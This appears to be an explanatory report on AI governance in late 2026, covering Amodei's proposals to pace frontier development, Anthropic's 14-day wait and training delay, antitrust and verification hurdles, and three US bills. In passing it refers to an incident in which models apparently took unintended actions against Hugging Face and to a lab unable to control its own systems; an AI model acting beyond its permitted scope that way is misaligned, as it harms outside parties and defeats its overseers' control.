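Amodei wanted an extra year or two, but he estimated that the American labs' lead over China was rarely more than six to twelve months. A slowdown of a year or two by American companies alone would use up that lead. China would have to either slow down too or have fewer resources, so Amodei wanted both talks and tighter controls on chip exports. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Amodei that the United States had enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. In September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

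An agreement on pace would need much more than a hotline, because each side would have to check what the other was doing in its data centres. Some of the technical work has begun. MIRI researchers reported that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if the operator records enough information about how it ran them. An inspector could in principle rerun a small part of a declared job and check whether the results matched, but this would not reveal undeclared data centres.

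Antitrust law was an obstacle to coordination even among American companies, since competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking the law whatever their motive. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue that autumn, most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

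A law that made every lab wait would avoid most of this difficulty, because companies that each obey a statute have not made a deal with one another. The labs' critics answered that antitrust law does not prevent a company from stopping by itself. Olle Häggström, who writes about AI risk, compared the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wrote that Amodei proposed to slow down to about 50, when the only safe course was to stop the car.

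In November, Amodei replied that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The models of competition between labs give his position some support, since in Gan's calculation most of the benefit of slowing down disappears when only one lab does it. But they don't justify continuing development at a lab that can't control the systems it already has. After the Hugging Face incident, Mowshowitz thought OpenAI in particular might need to halt and fix its models, whatever its competitors did.

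### The November essay

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline of federal legislation for companies at or near the frontier. The table lists its five elements, as Parekh summarises them, and the closest thing to each that Anthropic was already doing.

| Element | What the law would require | Anthropic's own step |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | Published risk reports |
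| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block releases and internal training | No general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access | METR, since October |
| Speed limit | A wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model helps build the next | A wait of 14 days |
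| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment past set capability levels without matching gains in safety | A delay of at least six weeks in training its next model |

He wanted these rules to come on top of existing liability for harm, so a company that complied could still face a lawsuit.

The speed limit was the most original part, and Parekh knew of no other head of a frontier lab who had proposed one. A lab that finishes a model much better at AI research than its predecessor would normally start using it to develop the next one the same day. Under the speed limit, capability researchers would have to keep using the old model for a waiting period, while those working on safety and security could use the new one immediately, giving safety research a head start.

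A lot depends on how the terms are defined, including which models are strong enough to count. Anthropic decides that itself for its own 14-day rule. Safety and capability research are also not always easy to tell apart, since work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless that the wait for each generation of Claude would be only 14 days. He now thought his earlier metaphor for Amodei's offer had been too generous, and compared the offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85. Häggström assumed that once AI was improving itself, it would take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. On that assumption, Anthropic's rule would add at most 84 days. A wait of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two Amodei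 had asked for in September. These figures are upper limits, because the old model would keep working on capabilities during every wait. Amodei called the 14-day wait a small first step and said Anthropic might lengthen it.

Anthropic gave up more with its other measures. It had delayed the start of its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work, including some of the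 company's most senior capability researchers. The company had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported the halt to general releases.

These measures look like costly signals by the test that Helen Toner and her co-authors proposed in 2023, since a lab that delays a model falls behind its competitors and may not catch up. Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month, and its shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, though one morning's price is weak evidence. Amodei described the measures as experiments, and Anthropic had already dropped one well-known promise to pause earlier that year.

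Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted growing criticism of Anthropic from the AI safety community, which the company had once counted as its closest ally. Part of the dispute was over Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy. Amodei wrote that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, but conceded that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz read this as an admission that Anthropic was racing to superintelligence in order to set an example along the way. He argued that setting an example would not justify the race if the industry's best practices were still far from adequate, as he believed they were. He still agreed with Amodei about liability and about leaving the states free to act.

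OpenAI responded the same day with similar calls for guardrails, according to the headline of *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

### Three bills in Congress

By the first week of December, members of Congress had three detailed proposals for regulating frontier AI. The oldest was the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July with four cosponsors from both parties (*Congress moves at tech pace*). It required independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

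*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
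|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Adam Schiff | Lori Trahan |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main control | Models must meet government standards before internal or public use | No release without the government's approval | Government can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding standards |
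| Direct limits on pace | Yes | No | No |

The MONITOR Act is the kind of licensing law that divided the labs in 2023. Hashim and colleagues think it would effectively write the Trump administration's current practice into law. That would at least give companies a procedure they could read in advance, which Anthropic did not have when the government shut down Fable 5 in June.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Its evaluators would work for the government, so they would have no reason to please the companies they tested. Critics had thought that evaluators under Anthropic's leaked draft would have such a reason. The act's evaluators would also examine a model before the company's own staff could use it. Most of the incidents and fears behind the pacing campaign concerned models inside the labs, and a test before public release would come too late to catch those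 problems. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders, which is roughly what happened to Hugging Face.

It is the only one of the three that directly addresses pace. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body within the Commerce Department, could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Amodei's speed limit would be easier to enforce, because an inspector can count days but has to estimate a rate of growth from tests that may not measure the right thing. However, a limit on growth would be harder to evade, because it would apply however a company achieved the improvement.

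The draft's biggest weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other provisions would take effect only after 18 months, which means July 2028 if Congress passed the draft in January 2027. Amodei warned in September 2026 that a dangerous swarm of agents might be possible within a year.

Passage is also uncertain. Maloy is the only Republican backing any of the current versions. Democrats will take control of Congress in January, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or two-thirds majorities in both chambers.

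### What had changed by December

By 5 December nobody had adopted a shared limit on the pace of AI development. The measures in force were mostly Anthropic's own, which the company could end whenever it chose. METR's evaluators were working at the company, which had postponed its next training run and was holding back new models from general release. Anthropic had also adopted the 14-day wait, but the rule would not be put to a real test until the company finished another model that advanced the frontier.

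Outside evaluation had come furthest toward being a common practice. A White House accord on superintelligence recommended that the whole industry take steps similar to Anthropic's, and the SI Force, a White House body, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor who visits to check a company's records may see much less than an evaluator who works there every day, so the value of these audits will depend on the access each lab grants.

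The longer waiting period, the capability thresholds and all three bills were still proposals. So was most of what the employees had asked for in July. The hotline with China would let the two governments report AI incidents to each other, but it gave neither a way to check how fast the other was developing AI.
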